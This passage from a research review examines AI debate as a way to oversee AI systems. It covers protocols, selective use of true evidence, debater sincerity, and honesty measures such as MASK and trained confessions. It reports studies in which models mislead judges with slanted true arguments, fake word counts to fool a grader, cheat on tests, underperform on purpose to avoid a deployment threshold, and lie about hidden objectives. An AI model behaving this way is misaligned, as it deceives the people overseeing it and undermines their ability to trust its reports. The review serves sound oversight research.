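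In the newer protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. Bob can follow the same sampling rule against every Alice, and an honest Alice with a suitable argument wins against every Bob. This should make training more stable. The guarantee also covers each individual question, whereas under the older protocol Alice might do well on average but get a few questions wrong.

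The researchers also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. For any method of checking Alice's argument, they construct two situations that have opposite final answers but differ only in how people would judge certain claims at the bottom. Each look-up has at most about a 1 in *ρᵈ* chance of revealing a difference, so Bob and the judge together need a number of look-ups roughly proportional to *ρᵈ*. This total includes Bob's own look-ups of what a person would say, so it doesn't contradict the results on doubly-efficient debate, where the judge checks only one step but Bob has read all of them.

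The limit applies as long as debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. A protocol might do better if it could use the inner workings of that judgement, as classical proof systems do with computer programs, but nobody can inspect human judgement that way. The researchers also suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, an ability their own protocol hardly uses.

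### Checking a robust argument without an opponent

If debate can handle only robust arguments, a developer may not need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) say it may be unrealistic to assume that two AI systems are equally able and have the right incentives to debate, and that one of them is truthful. They replace the opponent with a series of checks on a single system.

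The main condition is that changing a small fraction of the human judgements in a calculation, say 1%, must not change the result. A false result then requires more than 1% of the judgements to be wrong, so a few hundred spot checks will probably find a wrong one. The judge still has to confirm that the system calculated everything else correctly, including which questions to ask people. The protocol does this with proof techniques from cryptography.

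Chen and colleagues consider the condition natural because people make mistakes, and a result that depends on every human answer being right doesn't mean much. They suggest making a calculation more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Debate still has an advantage when nobody can specify the calculation in advance, because the single-system protocol needs a fixed description of the whole calculation. In the October 2026 protocol, Alice can build her argument as the debate proceeds, which is closer to how a researcher would defend a paper. Everyone must still agree beforehand on how smaller claims combine to support larger ones.

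### Correct answers, no answer and honest answers

All these protocols end with a narrow check, but their theorems are about whether the original answer is correct. The protocols differ in what happens when a correct answer lacks the kind of argument they require.

| Protocol | What a true answer needs | Guarantee when it has this | What may happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recursive debate | Debaters with unlimited computing power | The correct answer under optimal play | An obfuscated argument wins |
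| Doubly-efficient debate | A full written argument that people could check | The correct answer, with high probability if human judgements vary | Alice cannot establish the true answer |
| Prover-estimator debate | A stable argument whose claims Alice can answer | Correct answers to most questions at equilibrium | Alice's argument fails |
| Sensitivity-based debate | An argument below the sensitivity limit at every level, whose claims Alice can answer | The correct answer to each question, with high probability after enough debates | Alice loses |

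The last two protocols err on the side of rejecting arguments. Buhl and colleagues describe this as returning no answer when a question is unstable, which makes debate less useful but not less safe. In training, Alice still has to say yes or no, so developers need a way to tell when her answer is unreliable. Under prover-estimator debate, they can check her average reward. If it falls below a known threshold, training has not succeeded and they should not rely on her answers.

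The sensitivity rule also complicates the choice between judging answers, claims and conduct. If Alice truthfully lists 50 supporting papers out of 99, her answer is right and all her claims are true, but she loses because of how she argued. In that sense the protocol is a test of conduct. It doesn't depend on whether Alice is honest, because Bob can calculate the sensitivity of her argument without knowing her intentions.

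Honesty could still be easier to achieve than correctness. Buhl and colleagues mostly treat the two as the same, but at one point they suggest that a protocol might not need stability if it aimed "only for honesty rather than accuracy". Even if a long argument may be too fragile for anyone to guarantee its conclusion, a developer might be able to ensure that the system doesn't put forward a conclusion it could tell was wrong.

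The UK AI Security Institute later took up this idea in its list of open problems. Its researchers expect accidental mistakes to do less harm than deliberate ones, because a deliberate mistake can be placed where it does the most damage. They want a proof that preventing deliberate mistakes requires less stability.

In the institute's proposed test of honesty, a small program tries to pick out the system's errors. The program can use the debaters' abilities, so it could run the primality test and expose an Alice who says that RSA-2048 is prime. She would fail even if nobody could find the flaw in her argument. But an Alice who made an undetectable slip in a long physics argument could pass.

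So far this is a definition, not a protocol. The institute is still asking whether any definition of honesty would reduce the need for stability or make debate more efficient. The July and October 2026 papers are still about getting correct answers. The October lower bound applies to methods for checking whether an answer is correct, so it doesn't rule out a more efficient way to reward honesty.

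A developer who settled for honesty would also have to change the safety case. The current case relies on a limit on all errors, but an honesty guarantee would limit only those the system could have detected. The developer would have to show separately that the remaining errors, however many there were, could not add up to a disaster by accident.

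## Whether a debater can mislead with true statements

An obfuscated argument contains a false claim somewhere, even if nobody can find it. A debater may also mislead the judge without making a false claim, by choosing which true things to say. "Falls" did this in the second ice cube debate. The opponent then has to show the judge what is missing, because there is no false claim to expose.

### Revealing a picture one pixel at a time

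Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment on this in their 2018 paper, using images of handwritten digits that the two debaters could see and the judge could not. Each debater claimed that the image showed a different digit, and one of them was right. They took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen four or six. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose whichever ones helped their case.

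The judge was a neural network that the researchers trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. A search program, rather than a trained debater, chose each pixel. Before each choice, it tried 10,000 continuations and checked how the judge would respond, so both sides played close to their best against this judge.

Under one set of rules, the liar had to commit to a wrong digit at the start, and the judge compared only the two digits claimed. Under the other, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

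| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest role wins, no commitment | Honest role wins, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Opposed debaters gave the judge better evidence than random selection did, even when they did not have to commit to an answer. But in the best case, the liar still won about one game in nine using only true evidence.

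When the liar commits to an answer, the honest debater knows what to refute. Suppose the image shows a 5. If the liar has committed to 8, the honest debater needs pixels that fit a 5 better than an 8. Without a commitment, its two or three pixels have to rule out all nine other digits, and the liar can wait to see which of them the revealed pixels start to resemble. The researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded, so the improvement doesn't come from liars committing to poor lies. In a debate in words, stating an answer at the start serves the same purpose.

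Most of the successful lies were of a few kinds, such as claiming that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because their rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke. An honest debater therefore couldn't show that a digit was not an 8 by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink.

Debaters who can use words can point out what is missing from an image. In another game, they argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If the honest debater says that a spot is the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass. The honest debater can reply that grass would continue above and below the spot. Each false description commits the liar to further details that the honest debater can test. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to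 lie, but they reported no formal results.

### A model of selective evidence

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, generalized the pixel game into a model they call feature debate. In this model, the world is a long list of facts, called features, and the right answer to the question depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. They state their answers simultaneously, then take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*. The model leaves out lies about features because the judge could check any feature, so lying about one would not help a debater.

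At the end, the judge estimates the answer. The judge calculates probabilities correctly, but treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. Each debater's score is the distance between the estimate and its opponent's answer, minus the distance between the estimate and its own answer. A debate promotes truth if optimal play always produces the right answer.

Suppose the question is whether all five members of a committee are free on Friday. Each member has an independent one-half chance of being free, and in fact all five are. Each debater may reveal two facts. The debater arguing "yes" reveals that two members are free, which raises the judge's estimate from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8, or 12.5%. The debater arguing "no" can't show that anyone is busy, so they reveal two facts about the weather, which leave the estimate unchanged. The judge ends up much closer to "no" than to "yes".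 Under these rules, a debater who knows that everyone is free does best to answer 12.5%.

If each debater could reveal five facts, the debater arguing "yes" could open every diary and win. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that debate promotes truth when each debater can reveal as many features as the answer depends on, because either of them can then reveal everything relevant. If the limit is even one feature lower, the debate's outcome can be as wrong as the scale allows.

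The committee question is unfair to one side, since "yes" needs five facts and "no" would need only one. Other questions fail because they are unstable. Suppose the debate is about whether the number of free members is odd. The judge's estimate stays at 50% until the last diary is opened, so a debater who would lose can leave the remaining diaries closed. But if people are rarely free, the judge feels confident after every diary and changes sides each time a debater reveals another free member.

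A debater can also stall. "No" might reveal that one member has a dentist's appointment on Friday, which cuts the judge's estimate to zero. "Yes" must then use a turn to reveal that the dentist has cancelled. If "no" can raise several such problems, or one that takes several facts to rebut, "yes" may run out of turns before it can make its own case.

Selection does less harm when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of a used car. Suppose a pro of strength 1 doubles the odds that the car is a good buy, and a pro of strength 2 quadruples them. Cons lower the odds by the same factors. The car has one pro of strength 2, four pros of strength 1, and two cons of strengths 3 and 2. If the odds start out even, the full evidence makes them 2 to 1 in the car's favour, or 67%. If each debater can reveal only two facts and picks the strongest, the cons total 5 and the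 pros 3, so the judge's estimate is 20%. If each can reveal up to five, the judge sees all the facts and the estimate is 67%.

In the model, both sides use their strongest evidence, so the judge makes this error when one side has much more left unsaid than the other. Two strong cons can beat five weaker pros in a short debate. If debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge knows that no missing pro is stronger than the last one shown, but not how many are missing.

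Kovařík and Carey also suggest that developers check whether the result depends heavily on who speaks last, because if it does, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. The digit experiment fits this. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest role won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. With commitment, these figures were 90.4% and 87.4%.

The debaters in this model cannot make broad claims such as "everyone is free", which an opponent could disprove with a single diary. Kovařík and Carey expect such claims to shorten debates and favour consistent debaters, so debates in words may work better than their model suggests.

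### What a judge can infer from silence

Economists have studied similar problems with lawyers and lobbyists in mind. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assumed that the decision maker can verify the information the parties provide. A decision maker who understands the parties' motives and knows the subject may not need competition. Otherwise, competition is generally not enough, but it helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

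Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for this is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the decision maker to know it. Zero-sum debate seems to meet this condition, because a truth that hurts one debater helps the other. But a debater who wants to reveal the truth may be unable to if the rules allow only two diaries.

A more sceptical judge could do better in the committee debate. "Yes" would always choose free diaries to show, so its two diaries prove only that at least two people are free. On that evidence alone, the chance that all five are free is 1 in 26. However, "no" needed just one busy diary to win and didn't show one. A judge who is certain that "no" has seen every diary can therefore conclude that everyone is free.

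This inference depends heavily on what the judge knows about the debaters. If there is a 20% chance that the debater arguing "no" has seen none of the diaries, the judge should put the probability that everyone is free at only about 17%. The judge also needs to know that a single busy diary would have settled the question. On an unfamiliar subject, a weak judge may not know which missing facts would have been decisive.

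AI judges may not be sceptical enough to resist a misleading selection of true statements. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models collections of true social media posts about real news events, which other AI systems had chosen to suggest a false or unverified rumour. On average, the eight proprietary models accepted the rumour 74.4% of the time and the six open-weight models 70.6%. More than 60% of the time, the rumours also deceived AI judges that received the misled models' reports, even though some of these judges could consult the original posts.

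Susceptibility varied widely. Claude 3 Haiku accepted the rumour 91.5% of the time, and the newer Claude 4.5 Haiku 42.4%. Among the open-weight models, those trained for reasoning tended to do worse, perhaps because they were better at constructing links between unrelated facts. The experiment had no opponent to point out that nothing connected the facts, so it is evidence that AI judges need help with selective evidence, but it doesn't show whether debate provides that help.

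### Making it costly to hide evidence

The rules of a debate can also change what the debaters reveal. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies which rules make the listener most likely to reach the right conclusion, given limits on what debaters can say.

Who chooses the evidence can matter as much as the amount of evidence. In Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), a speaker makes a request whose merits depend on two facts, and the listener can check only one. Suppose the listener should agree only if both facts are favourable, and just one is. If the speaker chooses which fact is checked, the listener always agrees. If the listener picks one at random, the speaker succeeds half the time. An informed opponent would pick the unfavourable fact every time, which is the advantage debate is meant to provide.

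An opponent doesn't always increase disclosure, though. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study advisers who can hide evidence but not falsify it. An adviser may have no evidence, and one who has none cannot prove that. When revealing and hiding are both free, adding a second adviser doesn't change what the first reveals.

When hiding evidence is costly, adding a second adviser makes the first reveal more. An adviser who hides evidence hopes the decision maker will think its evidence is better than it is. But it expects the other adviser's evidence to move the decision maker back towards the truth, so it gains less by hiding its own. When revealing evidence is costly, the effect reverses. An adviser with mildly favourable evidence can avoid the cost by withholding it and expect the other's evidence to correct the decision maker's low opinion. Each adviser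 then reveals less, and adding the second can leave the decision maker worse off, even if the two advisers have opposite interests.

A strict word limit in an AI debate acts like a penalty for revealing evidence, because each fact uses up space. A judge who penalises concealment discourages hiding evidence instead. The model therefore supports judging debaters on their conduct, but it matches AI debate only loosely. The model's advisers have separate evidence, while AI debaters often know the same facts. Its decision maker also draws the correct conclusions when an adviser stays silent.

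Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can safely rely on opposed advisers when they are well informed and effectively deterred from misreporting. In AI debate, these conditions are most plausible for facts the judge can check. The UK AI Security Institute still considers the wider question open, and its researchers ask in *Economic Theory and Game Theory* under what assumptions debate fails when AI systems choose strategically what to reveal. They point out that most economic models treat advisers' aims as fixed, whereas training can change an AI system's aims.

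### When the verdict is right

Holland and colleagues consider a debater who wins with the right answer but uses the argument to influence the judge about something else. In their example, the debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Many true arguments would show that the bridge is unsafe, so the debater can choose those that also point towards neglect.

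The opponent has little reason to object, because its reward depends only on whether the bridge is unsafe. The judge reaches the right verdict, but may also form an opinion about a question that nobody debated.

Holland and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a mathematical version of debate. A debater can slant its reports so slightly that its chance of winning is unaffected, yet over many rounds these slants can reveal a lot about the second question. Holland and colleagues measure the information in the transcript rather than what the judge comes to believe, and they count an accurate hint as much as a misleading one. The result therefore shows that debaters can slant their reports in this way, but not that they would do so to deceive. A reward for winning gives them no particular reason to deceive, so the danger comes mainly from a system that already has some other aim.

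As a partial remedy, the researchers let the opponent challenge a slant that persists over several rounds, even if no single report is far enough off to challenge. In their model, a debater who has a true case and doesn't slant its reports still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a large enough persistent slant wins less than 1% of the time. Checking more rounds catches smaller slants but makes more work for the verifier. The guarantee covers only the kind of slant they studied.

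An AI system can also mislead with true statements across separate answers. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post by the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a system that advises researchers on which experiments to run. All its advice is sound and no single answer looks bad, but it consistently fails to mention something the researchers have overlooked.

One proposal is to make the system choose randomly among equally good answers. Suppose ten experiments are equally worthwhile, and one of them would expose a problem the system is hiding. If the system is free to choose, it can avoid that experiment indefinitely, but if it picks one at random for each request, there is only about a 4% chance that it never suggests that experiment in 30 requests.

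The team proposes a game to train this behaviour. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers as bad, and Alice then gives an answer. Alice wins if the rule doesn't flag her answer. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer of similar quality that his rule doesn't flag. Alice doesn't know the rule, so favouring any particular kind of answer is risky. With unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to choose at random among the top-scoring answers. If every bad answer has a good one close to it that scores about as well, at least half of her answers will be good.

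Half is a weak guarantee, and the team doesn't know how well the game would work with realistic computing power. A commenter objected that Bob could also choose rules that flag good answers, and that this might push a harmless Alice into giving bad ones half the time. The reply was that a random choice among high-scoring answers should usually be harmless, so a harmless Alice would already be close to the equilibrium.

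The commenter also questioned the research advice example, arguing that ordinary debate might be enough. If people would recognise the omission once a critic pointed it out, they would prefer advice that mentioned it, and the critic could earn a reward for raising it. The commenter accepted that this fails when the harm is too subtle for people to recognise even with the best explanation. The team added cases in which the harm comes from a series of steps and a reviewer sees only one of them.

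### What it costs to penalise misleading implications

The three instructions catch different kinds of misleading argument.

| How the debater misleads | Judge of answers | Judge of claims | Judge of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows only the evidence for a wrong answer | Rules against it if the opponent can show enough of the rest | Finds nothing false | Rules against it if the selection seems misleading |
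| Relies on a false inference without stating it | Rules against it if the judge sees the gap | Rules against it only if the inference itself comes up for decision | Rules against it once the opponent exposes the gap |
| Raises a problem but not its known solution | Rules against it if the opponent has room to reply | Finds nothing false | Rules against it if the debater evidently knew the solution |
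| Slants a case for the right answer | Rewards it | Finds nothing false | Rules against it if the opponent has a reason to object |
| Leaves out the same thing in many sound answers | Rewards each answer | Finds nothing false | Sees no pattern in a single debate |

Judging conduct covers the most cases but is the hardest standard to apply. Every debater with a word limit leaves things out. In the used-car debate, the side with the better case omitted three of its five pros, while the other side omitted nothing that helped it. To call an omission misleading, a judge needs some idea of what a fair account would include, and a judge who doesn't know the subject may not have one. The judges in Ought's film-review experiment often missed such omissions.

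Kovařík and Carey suggest, as a safeguard, that the debaters could argue about whether one of them was being fair, but warn that this second debate may be even harder to judge than the first. They also suggest giving people an exam to test whether a debate has improved their understanding. In the bridge example, the developers could ask judges afterwards what caused the damage and compare their answers with the full evidence. That would shift work from the judge to the developers, who would need to know which side questions to ask.

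Mistaken penalties could be common. Suppose one argument in ten misleads by omission, and the judge penalises 80% of these but also 20% of the fair ones. Out of 100 arguments, the judge would penalise 8 misleading ones and 18 fair ones. Training on such verdicts could teach debaters to fill their turns with caveats and to accuse their opponents of omissions, even trivial ones. A debater that left out a fact because it didn't know it would also find it hard to prove that the omission wasn't deliberate.

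Most of these problems would be avoided if the judge penalised an omission only when the opponent supplies the missing fact and it changes which answer the judge believes. Opponents would then gain nothing by complaining about trivial omissions, and the judge wouldn't have to imagine a perfectly fair account. But a judge who decides only which answer is correct would already side with the opponent in those cases, and the debater with the slanted case about the bridge would still win.

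## Whether it matters that debaters believe what they argue

A debater who omits a fact may be hiding it or may not know it. The transcript can look the same either way, but only hiding it is insincere. Experiments reveal little about this difference because in most of them, researchers make one debater insincere by giving it the wrong answer and telling it to win.

### Why researchers assign the sides

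Assigning sides makes debate and consultancy easy to compare, because researchers can measure both from the same 50% baseline. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the experiments with New York University's debate team, points out that a judge who guesses will be right half the time in a debate. The same is true in consultancy if the adviser is equally likely to defend either answer.

Assigning sides also gives judges enough false cases to catch. A model that picks the right answer 84% of the time would argue for a wrong answer on only about 20 of 128 questions if it chose its own side.

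The effects of truth and belief are hard to separate because a strong model usually believes the right answer. The debater defending that answer therefore tends to be both correct and sincere, while its opponent is neither. If the first debater wins more often, this could be because the truth is easier to defend or because a debater argues better for what it believes. Researchers can separate these explanations only by studying debates in which a model believes something false.

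### Google DeepMind's 2024 experiments

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, came closer to this than earlier work. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced each question to two possible answers. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as both debater and adviser. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. All four models are now several generations old.

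Each debate lasted three rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time. They could reason privately before each turn, but the judge saw only their arguments. In consultancy, the adviser defended the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another. The researchers also asked the judges to answer without help.

| Questions | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone | How often the debater model's own answer was right |
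|---|---|---|---|
| Three sets about an article that only the debaters could read | Better | Better for all but the weakest judge, though worse than letting the judge read the article | 88% |
| Five sets on mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with no article | Better | Little or no benefit for the two middle judges; worse for the weakest and the strongest | 84% |
| One set with images that everyone could see | Better | No clear difference | 71% |

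Debate beat consultancy throughout, but Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the adviser is wrong half the time. Debate helped most when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. More rounds made no significant difference, and asking judges to reason step by step tended to make their judgments worse, if it had any effect.

The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. The other 12 were questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Six of these were ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer chose an interpretation that supported it. Such a debater may not have said anything it disbelieved, so assigning a debater the wrong answer doesn't guarantee that it will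 be insincere.

### When the model picks its side

*Open consultancy*, a 2024 post by Roger, proposed letting an AI system choose which answer to defend, even if it might be scheming against its developers. According to the post, this can work if developers train the system to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. The hope is that the right answer will be the easiest to argue for convincingly, whether or not the system is sincere.

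Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and introduced open debate, in which one debater defends its preferred answer and the other has to oppose it. They asked the model each question directly, took its reply as its choice, and picked out existing transcripts in which a debater or adviser had defended that answer, instead of running new conversations. The open debates are therefore the assigned debates, sorted by the answer the model gave when asked directly.

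In open consultancy, the model was equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong, so judges were highly accurate when it had chosen correctly and did badly when it hadn't. In open debate, judges were slightly less accurate than in open consultancy when the model had chosen correctly, but much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly.

A less accurate judge can provide a more useful training signal, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model chooses correctly on 84 questions out of 100. A judge who always believes the model will be right 84 times but miss all 16 mistakes. Right and wrong answers then receive the same reward, so the reward gives no incentive to correct mistakes. Now suppose that, with an opponent present, the judge sides with the model 80% of the time when the model is right and 50% when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy falls to about 75%, but right answers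 win 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so the reward now favors right answers.

### Sincere but mistaken

By this measure, a model that defends its own wrong answer is sincere but mistaken. When the model had no opponent, judges were less accurate if it defended a wrong answer it had chosen than if it defended one the researchers had assigned. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is because the questions the model gets wrong are harder than average. Sincerity might also have made the model more convincing, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

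In open debate, the opponent is another copy of the same model. When the first copy is sincerely wrong, the second defends the right answer without believing it, and this insincere argument helps the judge catch the mistake. If both copies argued for their shared belief, neither would make the case against it.

This is a good argument for assigning at least one side, despite the principle that no debater should be forced to lie. But an opponent assigned the other side has to argue against the model even when the model is right. If the model is right 84% of the time, its opponent has to defend a wrong answer in 84% of debates, which is the training in deception that the principle is meant to prevent. Kenton and colleagues suggest testing a version in which both debaters choose freely, even if they choose the same answer.

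Another way to get two sincere debaters is to find two models that disagree. Jiang and colleagues did this when they compared debate with collaboration, and each debater defended the answer it had given independently. Debate didn't help their weak judges, so two sincere debaters are not always enough.

Those debaters may not have stayed sincere for long. In the collaborative version, where they could change their minds, GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer in 86% of the turns that followed a disagreement, and Kimi K2 Thinking did so in 35%. In a debate with fixed sides, a model like GPT-4o would often have to keep defending an answer it would otherwise have dropped.

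### How beliefs affect arguments

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, measured the models' beliefs before the debates began. They used questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models each question five times, took the most common reply as the model's belief, and then reworded the question. They discarded every question on which at least one model's view changed with the wording, leaving 145 of the original 300.

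The models then chose a side to defend before a judge whose described personality conflicted with their belief. For a model that put duty before retribution, for example, the judge might be a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. All four models changed sides much more often than when they knew nothing about the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o more often in debate. The prompt set winning as their goal, so they may only have been following instructions. Even so, the result shows that letting a model choose its side doesn't ensure that it will choose what it believes.

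In the debates, the models argued both for and against their beliefs. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and did not adopt the described personality. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. When the debaters took turns, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were almost equally persuasive when defending their beliefs, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell well behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against its beliefs.

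Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's own beliefs may explain much of the effect. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, the judge picked the same position in about 85% of the repeated debates on a question, whoever was arguing for it. One dilemma is whether a judge should accept a bribe, and another is whether a trainer should invent qualifications. The debate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably agreed with the debaters on many such questions, so it often already favoured the position a debater believed. A cleaner test would compare two equally skilled debaters arguing for the same position when only one of them believes it.

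The researchers then gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model, one for its belief and one against it, without revealing which was which. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they don't know whether this applies to AI. Another possible explanation is that an unpopular position needs more support.

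Given these two results, a judge would have tended to reward sincerity when picking the more convincing position, but insincerity when grading the quality of the arguments. Neither result measures accuracy, since the questions had no answer key. The researchers acknowledge that their method of measuring beliefs is weak, and they used no human judges.

### Models that resist lying

Developers train most models to be honest, which can make them poor stand-ins for a determined liar. Kenton and colleagues note that this training may have hampered the debaters arguing for wrong answers, and suggest repeating the experiments with models trained only to be helpful. Jiang and colleagues report that models trained with human feedback often refuse to argue for wrong answers.

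A reluctant debater can also drift towards its opponent's position. In their 2026 experiments with human and AI judges, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a broader position because they worried that two truthful debaters might end up saying the same thing in different words. In one debate, a debater defended the false statement that US policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. It had to argue in line with the broader false claim that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

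A debater's reluctance to lie can make debate look better than it is. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time when the lying debater tries hard, but in one debate in five that debater reveals that it is lying. The judge's measured accuracy rises to 68%, although the judge is no better at catching lies.

The problem is limited, because the debaters in the 2025 study defended positions they didn't hold without any special training in dishonesty. Rewards may also wear away reluctance to do this, as they did with the critics in the 2026 training runs. But results from models that lie badly are weak evidence about models that have learned to lie well.

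### Comparing statements with beliefs

A developer can use more than the transcript to judge sincerity. *The MASK Benchmark* measures it by asking a model about the same fact in two situations. Each of its 1,500 examples centres on a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). One prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, such as in a press statement or a grant proposal. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts, two further questions check that the model's answers are consistent.

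A second AI model extracts what the tested model claimed under pressure and what it said when asked neutrally. If the two conflict, the tested model counts as lying. If its neutral answer is false, it counts as inaccurate, which is scored separately. A model with no consistent belief can't count as lying.

The researchers tested 30 models in early 2025. Among ten prominent ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest, which is good evidence that the accuracy and honesty scores measure different things. When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its reply matched their classification 83.6% of the time.

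MASK is not a debate, since the model has no opponent and no judge to win over. It also counts only false statements, so it would miss the debater in the second ice cube example, who misled with true ones. And because it relies on the neutral answer being sincere, a model that told the same lie in both situations would pass.

Developers could ask debaters neutral questions in the same way, ideally by asking copies that hadn't seen the debate. This could show how often the winners disbelieved their own case. But if the answers affected the reward, the questions would no longer be neutral, and a debater could learn to claim to believe whatever it planned to argue.

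### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from the answer itself. After a model answers a user, it writes a second output that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't change the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward from cheating and get more for admitting it.

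OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Most of these failures seemed to come from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead.

In one experiment, a model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by putting false word counts after its sentences. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

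Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why the judge's weakness did less harm with confessions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward. If it cheats and then falsely confesses, it might also fool the judge half the time, but if it confesses honestly, it can point to the exact line of code that does the cheating. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, the model earns more by confessing honestly.

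This argument is close to the case for judging conduct in a debate, because a judge can check one admitted offence more easily than a whole answer. The argument works less well for subtle offences. If the judge had a 1% chance of noticing that a confession omits a subtle offence, and a 10% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking it as wrong, the model would do better to leave the offence out.

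Confessions are not debates either, because no opponent challenges them. A developer could ask debaters to confess after each debate, but would have to keep the confessions from affecting the verdict, because otherwise a debater would lose by admitting that it didn't believe its case. The confessions could therefore reveal which debaters were insincere, but wouldn't stop them from winning.

Barak and colleagues found that training made admissions more explicit on most tests, but apparently not on one that encouraged models to give wrong answers deliberately. The prompt for that test included a warning that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In many of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay under the limit. The researchers also warn that a model may confess honestly when asked about something but leave out anything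 nobody thought to ask about.

Other researchers have since trained models to incriminate themselves in different ways. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, gave AI agents a tool for reporting their own covert misconduct, which cut undetected successful attacks by GPT-4.1 from 56% to 6%. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit to simple factual lies. When questioned, these models also revealed hidden objectives almost perfectly, whereas the original model lied about them. A follow-up by Chaurasia, Tan and Li, *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, found that this training also made a model give more wrong answers to similar factual questions.

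Models can also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B falsely claimed four traits, such as a habit of inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a model with no hidden objective that produced a specific, sinister-sounding confession, whose details largely followed the wording of the question.

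Some models may know too little about themselves to report whether they believed their case. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did, and found almost no correlation (0.04). The models also understated how often they would behave harmfully. A confession should be easier to report accurately, because it covers something the model has just done, while those predictions were about situations the models knew only from a description. Still, a developer who asks a debater whether it believed its case would need an independent way to check the reply.

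## How often human judges reach the right answer, and why they err

A debater is rewarded for convincing the judge, regardless of what it believes. Developers therefore need to know how often people reach the right answer after a debate, and whether their mistakes follow a pattern debaters could exploit. Most experimenters have scored judges only on the final answer, so their results mainly help assess the case for judging correctness rather than honesty.

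### Questions about stories the judge has not read

Many experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In two early ones, Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions (*Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, 2022; *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, 2022). A debater with one or two turns has little chance to answer its opponent, and Carro and colleagues point out that these debates also took place without full access to the information.

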